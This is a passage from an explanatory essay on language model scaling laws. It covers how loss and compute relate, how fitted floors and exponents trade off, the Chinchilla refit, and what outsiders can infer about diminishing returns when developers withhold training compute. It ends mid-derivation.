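# Inferring diminishing returns from language model scaling curves when model size and compute are undisclosed

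## Loss, compute and three meanings of diminishing returns

A scaling curve relates how well a language model predicts text to the resources used to train it. Around 2020, researchers found that these curves are smooth over a very wide range, so a developer can train a few small models, fit a line through the results and forecast how well a much larger model will predict text before paying to train it. Outsiders use the same curves to argue about whether spending more on training is still worthwhile, which they usually call a question of diminishing returns.

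A scaling curve requires a prediction score and a measure of resources for each model. Since 2023, the companies with the strongest models have mostly not disclosed the resources they used. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released prediction scores for their models, but still not the resources. How much outsiders can infer from these scores depends on what a complete curve would show and which meaning of "diminishing returns" is intended, because only two of the three usual meanings are true of every ordinary scaling curve.

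### Loss and perplexity

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (usually a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and keeps adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning (practice on tasks, with rewards for success), turn the base model into an assistant that can write code or hold a conversation.

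Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to show how researchers score the prediction. Suppose each word is one token, and a model gives a probability of 0.10 to "really" after "I", 0.25 to "like" after "I really", and 0.05 to "chocolate" after "I really like" (these probabilities are invented). The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 1.39 and 3.00. Their average, 2.23, is the model's loss on the sentence. A lower loss is better. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.05, its loss would be 2.00. Real measurements average over far more text, which the developer keeps out of training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set aside 660 million tokens for this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

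Perplexity, here about 9.3, is e raised to the power of the loss. It is the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty. Loss is therefore the same as log-perplexity, which people often call just "perplexity".

A loss is hard to interpret without knowing the text it was measured on and how that text was split into tokens. Code is more predictable than prose, and each token is harder to predict if the tokenizer (the software that splits the text) makes longer ones. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) lists this among the main problems with comparing companies by loss, since each has its own tokenizer and data. Comparisons are much safer within one series of models, with the same test text and a consistent way of counting tokens.

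### Parameters, tokens and compute

Model size, N, is the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The training token count, D, is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeats. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues worked out how the three fit together. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Computing how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4N. That gives 6N operations per token, and over the whole of training:

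C ≈ 6ND

The approximation omits some smaller computations, such as part of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, but it is good enough for most purposes. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) puts the figure at 5.76 × 10^23, so the approximation misses about an eighth of the compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, N is the number of parameters active per token, not the total, which can be many times larger.

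Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can calculate the third, but many combinations of N and D give the same C. How compute is split between N and D affects performance. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens, and Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks. The split that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute is called compute-optimal.

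### The power law with a floor

The curve that researchers most often fit to loss and compute is

L(C) = E + K·C^(−g)

Here L is the loss and E is the loss floor, the value that L approaches as compute C grows without limit. The remaining term, K·C^(−g), is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. K sets the size of this term, and the scaling exponent g sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

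Loss has a floor because text is partly unpredictable. After "I really like", the next word might be "chocolate" or "trains", and no amount of training would let a model predict with certainty which one the writer chose. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) interpret the floor as an estimate of the data's entropy, the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor, and the reducible loss as the model's distance from that predictor. They could fit floors for images and video, but wrote that even the largest language models of the time did not allow a meaningful estimate for language. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had fitted language model loss without a floor, while noting that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero.

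Later fits do include a floor for language, and its value depends on the text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) estimates a floor of 1.84 for FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and 1.69 for FineWeb-Edu, a more heavily filtered version. These floors are extrapolated from models whose loss is still some way above them, and an error in the floor also causes an error in the fitted exponent.

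Compute stands in for both model size N and the amount of training data D in this formula. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted loss with one term that shrinks as N grows and another that shrinks as D grows. If a developer always splits compute optimally between N and D, both terms fall as the same power of C, and their sum is the single term K·C^(−g). The formula therefore describes well-split training runs, and a model with a poor split will have a higher loss than the formula predicts for its compute.

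Plots of scaling laws usually have logarithmic axes, on which each equal step to the right multiplies compute by ten. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms turns the law into

log(L − E) = log K − g·log C

which is a straight line with slope −g. A straight line on such a plot means that every tenfold increase in compute removes the same *proportion* of the reducible loss. It does not mean that every tenfold increase takes the same amount off the loss. And the line is straight only for the reducible loss: plot the raw loss on the same axes and it bends toward the floor, with nothing having gone wrong.

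The law is an empirical regularity and may not continue to hold. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local model because the slope can differ between regimes. But it has extrapolated well at least once. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company fitted a power law with a floor to models that used far less compute than GPT-4 and, shortly after GPT-4's training began, used the fit to predict its final loss with high accuracy.

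### Three claims under one phrase

The table uses a scaling law with a floor of 1.80 and an exponent of 0.18, and a first model with a reducible loss of 0.30. These numbers are made up but realistic, since the floor lies between the two floors just mentioned and the FineWeb fit implies a compute exponent of about 0.18. One unit of compute is the amount the first model used.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Loss | Fall since the previous row | Fall per added unit of compute |
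|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 2.100 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.198 | 1.998 | 0.102 | 0.0113 |
| 100 | 0.131 | 1.931 | 0.067 | 0.00075 |
| 1,000 | 0.087 | 1.887 | 0.044 | 0.00005 |

Every row obeys the law exactly. Someone looking at the table could still say that returns are diminishing, and be right in two ways.

**Each extra FLOP lowers the loss by less.** The slope of the curve at any point is the exponent times the reducible loss, divided by the compute so far. As compute grows, the reducible loss shrinks and the divisor grows, so the curve must flatten. In the example, the reduction in loss per added unit of compute shrinks about fifteenfold from one row to the next. This is a weak claim. It would be true even if every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by the same amount forever, because each tenfold increase adds ten times as much compute as the one before.

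**Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.** Going from C to 10C removes a fraction 1 − 10^(−g) of the reducible loss at C, where g is the exponent. With g = 0.18, that fraction is 34%. Since less reducible loss remains each time, successive tenfold increases lower the loss by 0.102, 0.067 and 0.044. The reductions shrink for any positive exponent, even if the loss floor is zero.

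In the example, the first fall of 0.102 in loss requires a tenfold increase in compute, and a second fall of the same size requires a further 55-fold increase. A third is impossible because only 0.096 of reducible loss would remain. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, described a similar pattern in success at programming tasks when it wrote of "sharply diminishing returns" some years ago. It put the pass rate at about 65% for a computing budget of $10 million, 75% for $100 million and 80% for $1 billion. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, instead describes a growing burden, and argues that its size in practice depends on efficiency as well as on the exponent. That seems right, and it is one reason why a shrinking gain per tenfold increase in compute does not by itself mean that progress will slow down.

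**The newest models fall short of the earlier trend.** Suppose a law fitted to smaller models predicts a loss of 1.931 at 100 units of compute, but a developer trains a model with that much compute and gets 1.950. The law's algebra does not account for this shortfall of 0.019. If the shortfall is real and persists in larger models, the old law no longer describes how loss changes with scale.

If a scaling law of this form holds exactly, each additional FLOP reduces loss by less than the one before, and so does each tenfold increase in compute, from the smallest model onward. The curves of 2020 already implied both, so neither is a recent discovery. A shortfall, meaning a loss higher than the law predicts, would be new information. Most disputes about whether scaling has "hit a wall" are about whether there is a shortfall, even when the participants cite shrinking gains as evidence.

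A shortfall can also have ordinary causes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that returns diminish when either model size or data stays fixed while the other grows, so a developer who ran out of fresh text could land above the curve even if the law for balanced growth had not changed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that some developers deliberately train small models on far more tokens than the compute-optimal split calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Such a model also lands above the curve, since its loss is higher than the same training compute could have achieved.

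Detecting a shortfall also requires knowing the compute. The scaling law in the example predicts a loss of 1.950 for a model trained with 47 units of compute. An outsider who knows only the loss therefore cannot tell whether the model used 100 units and did worse than predicted, or used 47 and did as well as predicted.

### Loss is not usefulness

None of these claims is about how useful a model is or how much money it makes. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a test text, most of which have nothing to do with whether a model can fix a bug or check a contract. A fall of 0.067 in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in usefulness or revenue.

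The clearest counterexample comes from OpenAI's own models. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the recent disclosures. Yet o3 scores 149 and GPT-4.5 only 137 on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into a single number. The explanation is mostly reinforcement learning, which OpenAI applied heavily to o3. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage at all, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out. (This is Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer.)

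Small falls in loss can also matter a lot. Henighan and colleagues retrained image-generating models to classify images. Larger models continued to classify better even at sizes where the generative loss had nearly flattened out, and they concluded that nearing the loss floor need not mean diminishing returns in what a model has learned. Because the experiment used images, it shows that the same could happen with text, but not how large the effect would be. CSET similarly argued that shrinking gains may still justify rising costs, and that a relatively small improvement may be what "unlocks" a valuable capability.

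Individual skills can also follow different trends. GPT-4 mostly matched forecasts based on smaller models on programming problems, but did worse than forecast on the easiest group. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had become less accurate as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### What developers publish and what they withhold

In 2022, outsiders could look up the size and training data of the largest language models. Hoffmann and colleagues published a table of their parameters and training tokens, including OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens), Google's LaMDA and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG. Anyone could then estimate the training compute with the 6ND formula.

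Disclosure changed with the GPT-4 report of March 2023, in which OpenAI withheld the model size, hardware, training compute and details of the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". The report included a scaling curve, with compute on the horizontal axis plotted as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see the curve's shape but not how much compute any model on it had used.

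Withholding then became usual among the leading developers, though disclosure increased for a time in 2024. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scoring of AI companies by academic researchers, rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when several companies revealed their training compute for the first time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average fell back to 40 and that companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. Some of the drop may come from changes to the questions and to the list of companies. But AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, published a training compute figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and none in 2025.

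Loss, by contrast, is now being disclosed. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's base models back to GPT-3.5, and acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Anthropic published its own losses on December 4. Both companies plot loss against time, as does *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which uses OpenAI's figures.

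Public information about training compute is so far little more than an upper bound. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, but he gave no figure for any individual model. Raschka welcomed OpenAI's curve the day it appeared and added that he would still love to see it plotted against training FLOPs.

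## What a fit establishes when size, data and compute are all known

Suppose a developer published the size, training tokens and final loss of every model it had trained. Outsiders could then estimate how loss depends on size and data together, usually with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is again the loss floor. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Fitting the formula means estimating E, A, B, a and b. With good data, the fit gives reliable estimates of returns over the range of compute that the developer tested. Even with full disclosure, its estimate of the floor is much less reliable, and therefore so is its estimate of returns at the scale of the newest models.

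### Fitting the formula

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens each. Runs like these have to vary size and data separately, because if every larger model also got proportionally more text, the results would not show which of the two had lowered the loss.

Part of the grid consisted of fixed-compute comparisons. The team chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each one, with smaller models getting more tokens. At each budget, loss plotted against size forms a U-shaped curve, because a model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large is trained on too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each curve and took the parabola's lowest point as the best size for that budget. This gives the best split between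 size and data, but no estimate of the floor.

They estimated all five numbers by fitting the formula to all the runs at once. For each run, the software compares the logarithm of the predicted loss with the logarithm of the observed loss, so a 1% miss counts the same at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 2. It then searches for the values that minimize the total Huber loss, a statistical penalty distinct from the model's own loss. This penalty grows with the square of the error up to about 0.1% of the loss and only linearly beyond that, which makes the regression robust by keeping a few failed runs from shifting the curve much. Since the search can settle on a solution that is only locally best, the team repeated it from a grid of starting points and kept the best result.

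### From two exponents to one

Measuring returns to compute requires a single curve of loss against compute, C. Each point on the curve is the lowest loss that any choice of N and D can reach for that C, given that C = 6ND.

Start by replacing D with C/(6N). The reducible loss becomes

A·N^(−a) + B·(6N/C)^b

A larger N shrinks the first term and increases the second, because a bigger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The minimum is where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition by N gives

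a·A·N^(−a) = b·B·D^(−b)

At this point, making the model 1% larger saves exactly as much loss as the 1% cut in data costs. Solving for N, and then using D = C/(6N), gives

N = G·(C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(a/(a+b)), where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b))

Now put these back into the formula. The size term falls as N^(−a), which is C raised to the power −ab/(a+b). The data term falls as D^(−b), which is C raised to the same power. They therefore add up to a single term:

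L(C) = E + K·C^(−g), with g = ab/(a+b)

This is the curve from the previous section, and g is its scaling exponent. g is always smaller than both a and b because compute is split between size and data. If a and b are equal, ten times the compute allows only about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens, so g is half of a.

### Two fits to the same experiments

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked the published values in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a chart in the original paper, reading size and compute from each dot's position and loss, to within about 0.01, from its color. They left out five runs with unusually high losses and very few tokens per parameter, then repeated the fit.

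The original values fit the data poorly for two reasons. The paper rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The fitting software also stopped before it reached the best solution, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. This early stopping explains some implausibly narrow confidence intervals. The paper reported that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455, but Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

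The table gives both fits, using the unrounded original values, and a third that restores the five outliers. The last two rows follow from the formula for g.

| | Hoffmann et al. | Refit | Refit with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.89 |
| Size exponent a | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.345 |
| Data exponent b | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.452 |
| Compute exponent g | 0.155 | 0.178 | 0.196 |
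| Reducible loss removed per tenfold | 30% | 34% | 36% |

The exponent can be quite different for other text and other model families. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on C4, a collection of web pages, and got 0.353 for both a and b, which makes g about 0.18. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) lists exponents from 2026 for three model families in a footnote, and these give a g of only 0.10 to 0.11. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute removes just over a fifth of the reducible loss.

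The refit has a higher exponent than the original fit but predicts a smaller gain from further scaling, because its floor is also higher and leaves less loss to remove. Going from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.030 under the original values and by 0.021 under the refit.

### Why the floor and the exponent trade off

The next table shows the loss that each fit predicts, assuming the best split between model size and data under that fit. The first four rows lie within the range of the fixed-compute runs. The fifth row uses the same compute as Gopher and Chinchilla, and the last uses 33,000 times the compute of the largest fixed-compute run.

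| Compute (FLOP) | Hoffmann et al. | Refit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^18 | 3.023 | 3.033 | 0.010 |
| 6 × 10^19 | 2.624 | 2.624 | 0.000 |
| 6 × 10^20 | 2.345 | 2.352 | 0.007 |
| 3 × 10^21 | 2.201 | 2.219 | 0.017 |
| 5.76 × 10^23 | 1.918 | 1.974 | 0.056 |
| 10^26 | 1.795 | 1.880 | 0.085 |

The floors differ by 0.12, yet over a 500-fold range of compute the curves are never as much as 0.02 apart. The reason is that a short stretch of data mainly shows how high the curve is and how steeply it falls. Plotted against the natural logarithm of compute, its downward slope at any point is

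g × (L − E)

Raising the floor E shrinks L − E, but a larger g restores the slope, g(L − E). At 6 × 10^19 FLOP, the slope is 0.155 × 0.931 with the original values and 0.178 × 0.806 with the refit, or about 0.144 in both cases. Because the curves have the same height and slope there, they can differ only in how quickly they flatten. Measuring that difference requires very precise losses or a very wide range of compute.

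Besiroglu and colleagues could still reject the original values decisively because their 240 runs varied size and data separately. They could not have done so with a handful of models along the best-split curve, which is roughly what a company's public releases would provide.

Small differences between the fits inside the tested range become large outside it. Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and reported a loss of 1.85 on this text. That loss would be 0.055 worse than the trend under the original values, but 0.03 better than the trend under the refit. Even with everything disclosed, the two fits lead to opposite conclusions about whether scaling has started to disappoint.

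The disagreement looks even larger in units of compute. Reaching a loss of 1.88 takes 10^26 FLOP under the refit but only about 2 × 10^24 under the original values, a 50-fold difference. By about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the original curve falls below the refit's floor, a loss that no amount of compute can reach under the refit.

### What confidence intervals leave out

Besiroglu and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling their 240 runs 4,000 times and fitting the formula to each sample. The standard error on the floor was 0.03, about half of the 0.063 of reducible loss that the refit leaves at 10^26 FLOP. For models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, their fit is also consistent with a best ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

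Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they do not account for how much the estimates depend on which runs are included. Restoring the five outliers, about 2% of the data, raised the floor by 0.07, more than twice its standard error. The exponent also rose, as the trade-off would suggest.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured the problem more directly. They used the standard procedure to fit a curve to each of four published sets of runs, including one from Meta's Llama 3, then searched for all the other curves that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest tested compute, the most and least optimistic of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss.

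Some of that spread comes from the software, since the standard procedure missed the best possible fit by between 2% and 180%. Better software does not remove the ambiguity, because on synthetic data Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit but differed by a factor of 75 at the same distance.

All of this assumes that the formula is correct, but it may be slightly wrong. *Skaling* (2026) reports that it accounted for 99.5% of the variation in one large set of runs, yet made errors two to three times as large outside the fitted range as inside it. A rival formula, in which size and data interact, reduced most of those errors but barely helped with the models furthest from the fitted range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the original formula described the full set of Hoffmann and colleagues'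 own runs well. When fitted only to the runs that used less compute, however, it predicted poorly across a 50-fold gap in compute, and its predictions got worse as the gap widened.

OpenAI could still forecast GPT-4's final loss accurately because predicting one loss is much easier than locating the floor. At Chinchilla's compute, nearly 200 times that of the largest fixed-compute run, the losses predicted by the two fits in the table agree to within 3%. A developer that keeps its methods consistent can therefore plan its next model with a curve whose floor is quite wrong. An argument about whether returns are running out depends much more on the floor.

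### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The two founding papers gave developers different advice. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both model size and tokens by a factor of about 3.2. For two years developers mostly followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice, training ever larger models on roughly 300 billion tokens.

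Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow faster than data. The first contributing factor Hoffmann and colleagues identified was the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step adjusts the parameters, and developers usually reduce it toward the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model and read off losses partway through. A model halfway through a long schedule has not yet had its final small adjustments, so its loss is higher than that of a model whose schedule ends there. Using these losses made training on fewer tokens look less effective than it is.

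They also pointed to model size. Many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of theirs had more than 500 million. They saw a slight curve in the relationship that a fit to small models would miss.

The choice of which parameters to count also mattered because the models were small. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers and whose count is the vocabulary size times the model's width. In the smallest of Hoffmann and colleagues' models, whose dimensions appear in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), embeddings account for 16 million of 44 million parameters, or 37%. In a model with 163 million parameters, they account for 15%. Between these two models, total size grows 3.7-fold, but the count without embeddings grows 5.0-fold. Leaving embeddings out therefore makes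 the best model size appear to rise faster with compute than it does.

By 2024, researchers had mostly reconciled the two results. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) credits a study by Porian and colleagues, which traced the gap to minor differences in method: the compute used by the model's last layer, the warm-up period in which the learning rate rises, and whether researchers tuned the training settings for each model size. That list does not include the decrease in learning rate late in training, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected was the main cause.

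The papers also report very different exponents, partly because they fitted different kinds of curve. Kaplan and colleagues found 0.076 for size and 0.095 for data, which combine to a compute exponent of 0.042. But they fitted the loss with a floor of zero, the extreme case of the trade-off above. To match the slope of Hoffmann and colleagues' curve, a curve with no floor would need an exponent that falls from about 0.07 at the lowest compute tested to about 0.04 at the highest.

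### Errors in the split and errors in the floor

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling law research, that the choice of equation, training setup and optimization method can each change the fitted law and a study's conclusions. Most research focuses on how to divide compute between model size and data. Weng's tutorial, *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, treats that allocation as the core of the subject.

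Mistakes in the split between model size and data waste fairly little compute. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the method of fitting a parabola to each fixed-compute valley. A real valley is lopsided whenever a and b differ, so the parabola's lowest point falls slightly to one side of the true one, even with perfect data. Choosing model sizes that are not centered on the valley adds a further error. On the runs that Meta used to plan Llama 3, the method gave a token count about 60% higher than a fit of the full formula did. Czech and colleagues estimate that using this higher count would waste only 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million, because the valley is nearly flat around its lowest point.

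Their paper also shows that the data only weakly determine some of the five numbers. In a simulation without noise, changing A or B near the best solution barely affected the fit, which is one reason the software has trouble finding that solution. To address this, they search over only a and b, and use linear regression to find the best E, A and B for each pair.

Kricheli and colleagues studied what happens when every run has the same number of tokens per parameter, a common shortcut. If D is always 20N, for example, the size term and the data term shrink at almost the same rate, so even careful fitting can't separate them well. In tests with models of 5 to 77 million parameters, they compared runs along 12 nearby ratios with runs spread over a full grid of sizes and data. The full grid gave better predictions in 97% of comparisons. On text from Wikipedia, the estimated best model size grew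 as C^0.36 with one design and C^0.68 with the other. In ten public sets of runs, some with larger models, the more spread-out runs gave better predictions only about half the time.

Runs at one ratio of tokens to parameters can still determine the combined curve at that ratio, subject to the usual trade-off between floor and exponent, and this may be enough for someone who only wants to know about returns to compute. The runs cannot show how much a developer raised the loss by choosing a different ratio, for instance by training a small model on extra tokens. An outsider would need that number to tell a deliberate choice from a real shortfall.

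### Two economic conclusions

Some researchers have used these laws to draw conclusions about money. Those conclusions require further assumptions, and most of the disagreement is about the assumptions.

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue in a working paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, that the gap between rich and poor developers will eventually narrow. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarizes the argument in the research brief *AI* (2026). In this argument, two developers start with $1,000 each. One keeps spending that amount, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year. Both train on the same kind of text and benefit equally from better chips and algorithms.

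Since they share a floor, it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other:

gap = K × (C_poor^(−g) − C_rich^(−g))

The gap in loss starts at zero and grows as the rich developer pulls ahead, then shrinks because both losses are approaching the same floor and the rich developer has less left to gain. According to the brief, better algorithms double what a fixed budget buys about every eight months and better hardware doubles it about every two years, so together they quadruple it each year. With those rates and a g between 0.155 and 0.178, the gap peaks after about three years. By the tenth year, the rich developer is spending 366,000 times as much as the poor one, but the gap is less than half its peak.

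Diminishing returns alone would not produce this result, because if chips and algorithms stopped improving, the poor developer's loss would never fall and the gap would only widen. The result therefore depends heavily on the poor developer getting every improvement as soon as the rich one does, which is doubtful when companies keep their best methods secret.

The argument also holds only if a smaller gap in loss means a smaller gap in what the models can do. The brief notes several exceptions. In competitive settings, a small advantage can decide the outcome. A model trained on synthetic data might learn skills that predicting human text does not measure. Some of the convergence on benchmarks may simply reflect that no model can score above 100%. The argument seems sound for loss but much weaker for power or profit.

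Hao and Merrill instead ask how fast a profit-maximizing company should increase its training compute, which requires an explicit link from scaling to revenue. In their model, a monopolist chooses its language model's size, the amount of training data and how many output tokens to sell. Quality depends on whichever of size and data is the tighter constraint, so increasing only the other does nothing. Quality rises without limit as a power of size, which in effect makes it the inverse of reducible loss. Each customer has a minimum quality below which the language model is useless to them, and the price the company can charge depends on how many customers' minimums it meets.

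The crucial unknown is how those minimum levels are distributed. The price rises in proportion to quality if each step up in quality brings in as many new customers as the last, but further improvements earn little if most customers are already satisfied. In this model, a single number, γ, describes the distribution, where −1 means proportional growth and higher values mean that demand levels off sooner.

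They then compare the model with estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that training compute grows fivefold a year, computation per dollar 1.37-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. With γ at 0, which they consider a reasonable default, compute can profitably grow at most 4.1-fold a year, so companies are expanding too fast. The current rate fits the model only if γ is about −0.77 or lower, meaning that customers' willingness to pay hardly levels off. If hardware stopped improving or developers ran out of new text, fivefold growth would be too fast even with γ at −1.

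These figures are upper limits, so growth below them is not necessarily profitable. They may also be loose. The paper's formula for other values of γ gives a limit that falls toward 1.37-fold a year as γ approaches 0 from below, while the separate calculation for γ = 0 gives 4.1. The assumptions about the market matter at least as much. Hao and Merrill acknowledge that the answer could change with competition, AI that speeds up its own development, or improvements valuable enough for demand to grow faster than quality. Even a complete scaling curve can't show whether any of these applies.

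## What can still be inferred when the compute axis is missing or unlabelled

Outsiders rarely get a complete scaling curve for the strongest models. They more often see losses plotted against compute in an undisclosed unit, against an unnumbered logarithmic axis, or against release dates. They can still learn most of what matters about returns if only the unit of compute is missing, but almost nothing if they know only the order of the models.

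### Identification and partial identification

Economists distinguish two reasons why data may fail to answer a question. There may be too few observations, a problem that shrinks as researchers collect more, or the observations may be of a kind that could not settle the question however many there were. The second is called an identification problem. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) credits Koopmans with first formalizing the distinction in 1949. To separate the two problems, Koopmans imagined knowing the exact probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply, and asked what would still be unknown.

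For most of the twentieth century, researchers treated identification as all or nothing. Manski helped develop the study of cases in between. A quantity is partially identified if the data and the stated assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value. Economists call this range the identification region. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, describes it as the set of values that could all have generated the same observable data under those assumptions.

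Missing survey answers are a simple example. Suppose 80% of people reply to a yes-or-no question and 60% of those who reply say yes. Then 48% of everyone surveyed said yes. The 20% who didn't reply might all have answered yes or all have answered no, so the true share lies between 48% and 68%. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow that range. An analyst could get an exact answer of 60% by assuming that the people who didn't reply resemble those who did, but the precision would come entirely from that assumption.

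Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that a conclusion becomes less believable as the analyst assumes more. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), he criticizes researchers who respond by switching to a question they can answer exactly but that nobody needed answered. Critics usually object that his approach can give ranges too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran came to that view about an early version he had helped to propose. Manski answers that a wide range is an honest report of what the data can support.

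In one of the earliest results in this literature, Ragnar Frisch worked out in 1934 how to bound the slope of a line when the quantity on the horizontal axis contains measurement error. Scaling curves with undisclosed compute have a similar problem on their horizontal axis, though the error is usually more severe than the random noise Frisch considered.

The table shows what can still be identified in five cases if the law L = E + K·C^(−g) holds exactly and there are plenty of models. It therefore doesn't account for imprecision.

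| What the axis shows | Floor E | Exponent g | Coefficient K | Shortfall against trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compute in an unknown unit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Log scale, no values | Yes | Up to an unknown factor | No | Yes |
| Order of compute only | Only that it is below the lowest loss | No | No | Only if loss rises with compute |
| Calendar date | Only if effective compute grew steadily | Mixed with that growth | No | Mixed with changes in that growth |

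### Compute in FLOP or in an unknown unit

If the axis gives compute in FLOP, three models are enough in principle to solve for the floor, the coefficient and the exponent, and a fourth can be used to check for a shortfall. In practice, the floor and exponent trade off against each other, as they did in the two fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' data.

The estimate of the floor also depends heavily on the assumed formula. Without it, even unlimited data over a limited range of compute could not determine the floor, because the curve might take any shape beyond that range. Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, compares this to the classical result in medical statistics that a study following patients for a limited time cannot establish what share are permanently cured.

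To test how misleading a fitted floor can be, Ignatov simulated curves of error against resources with a true floor of zero, each with about as many models as a typical published curve, and fitted the usual power law with a floor. Depending on how the simulated curve bent, the fitted floor made up from 1% to 98% of the error. Across 117 published curves the median share was 96%, which the simulation could produce without any true floor. These curves measure error rates, not language model loss, so the numbers may not carry over, but they are a good reason to distrust a floor that comes only from a fit.

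Leaving the loss floor out of the fit doesn't solve the problem. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits loss against model size for six models in the open Pythia family, all trained on 300 billion tokens. In that fit, dropping the floor nearly halves the exponent and makes the mean squared error almost ten times as large.

Now suppose the chart shows compute in an unknown unit. True compute is C = u·x, where readers can see x but not u. Putting this into the law gives

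L = E + (K·u^(−g))·x^(−g)

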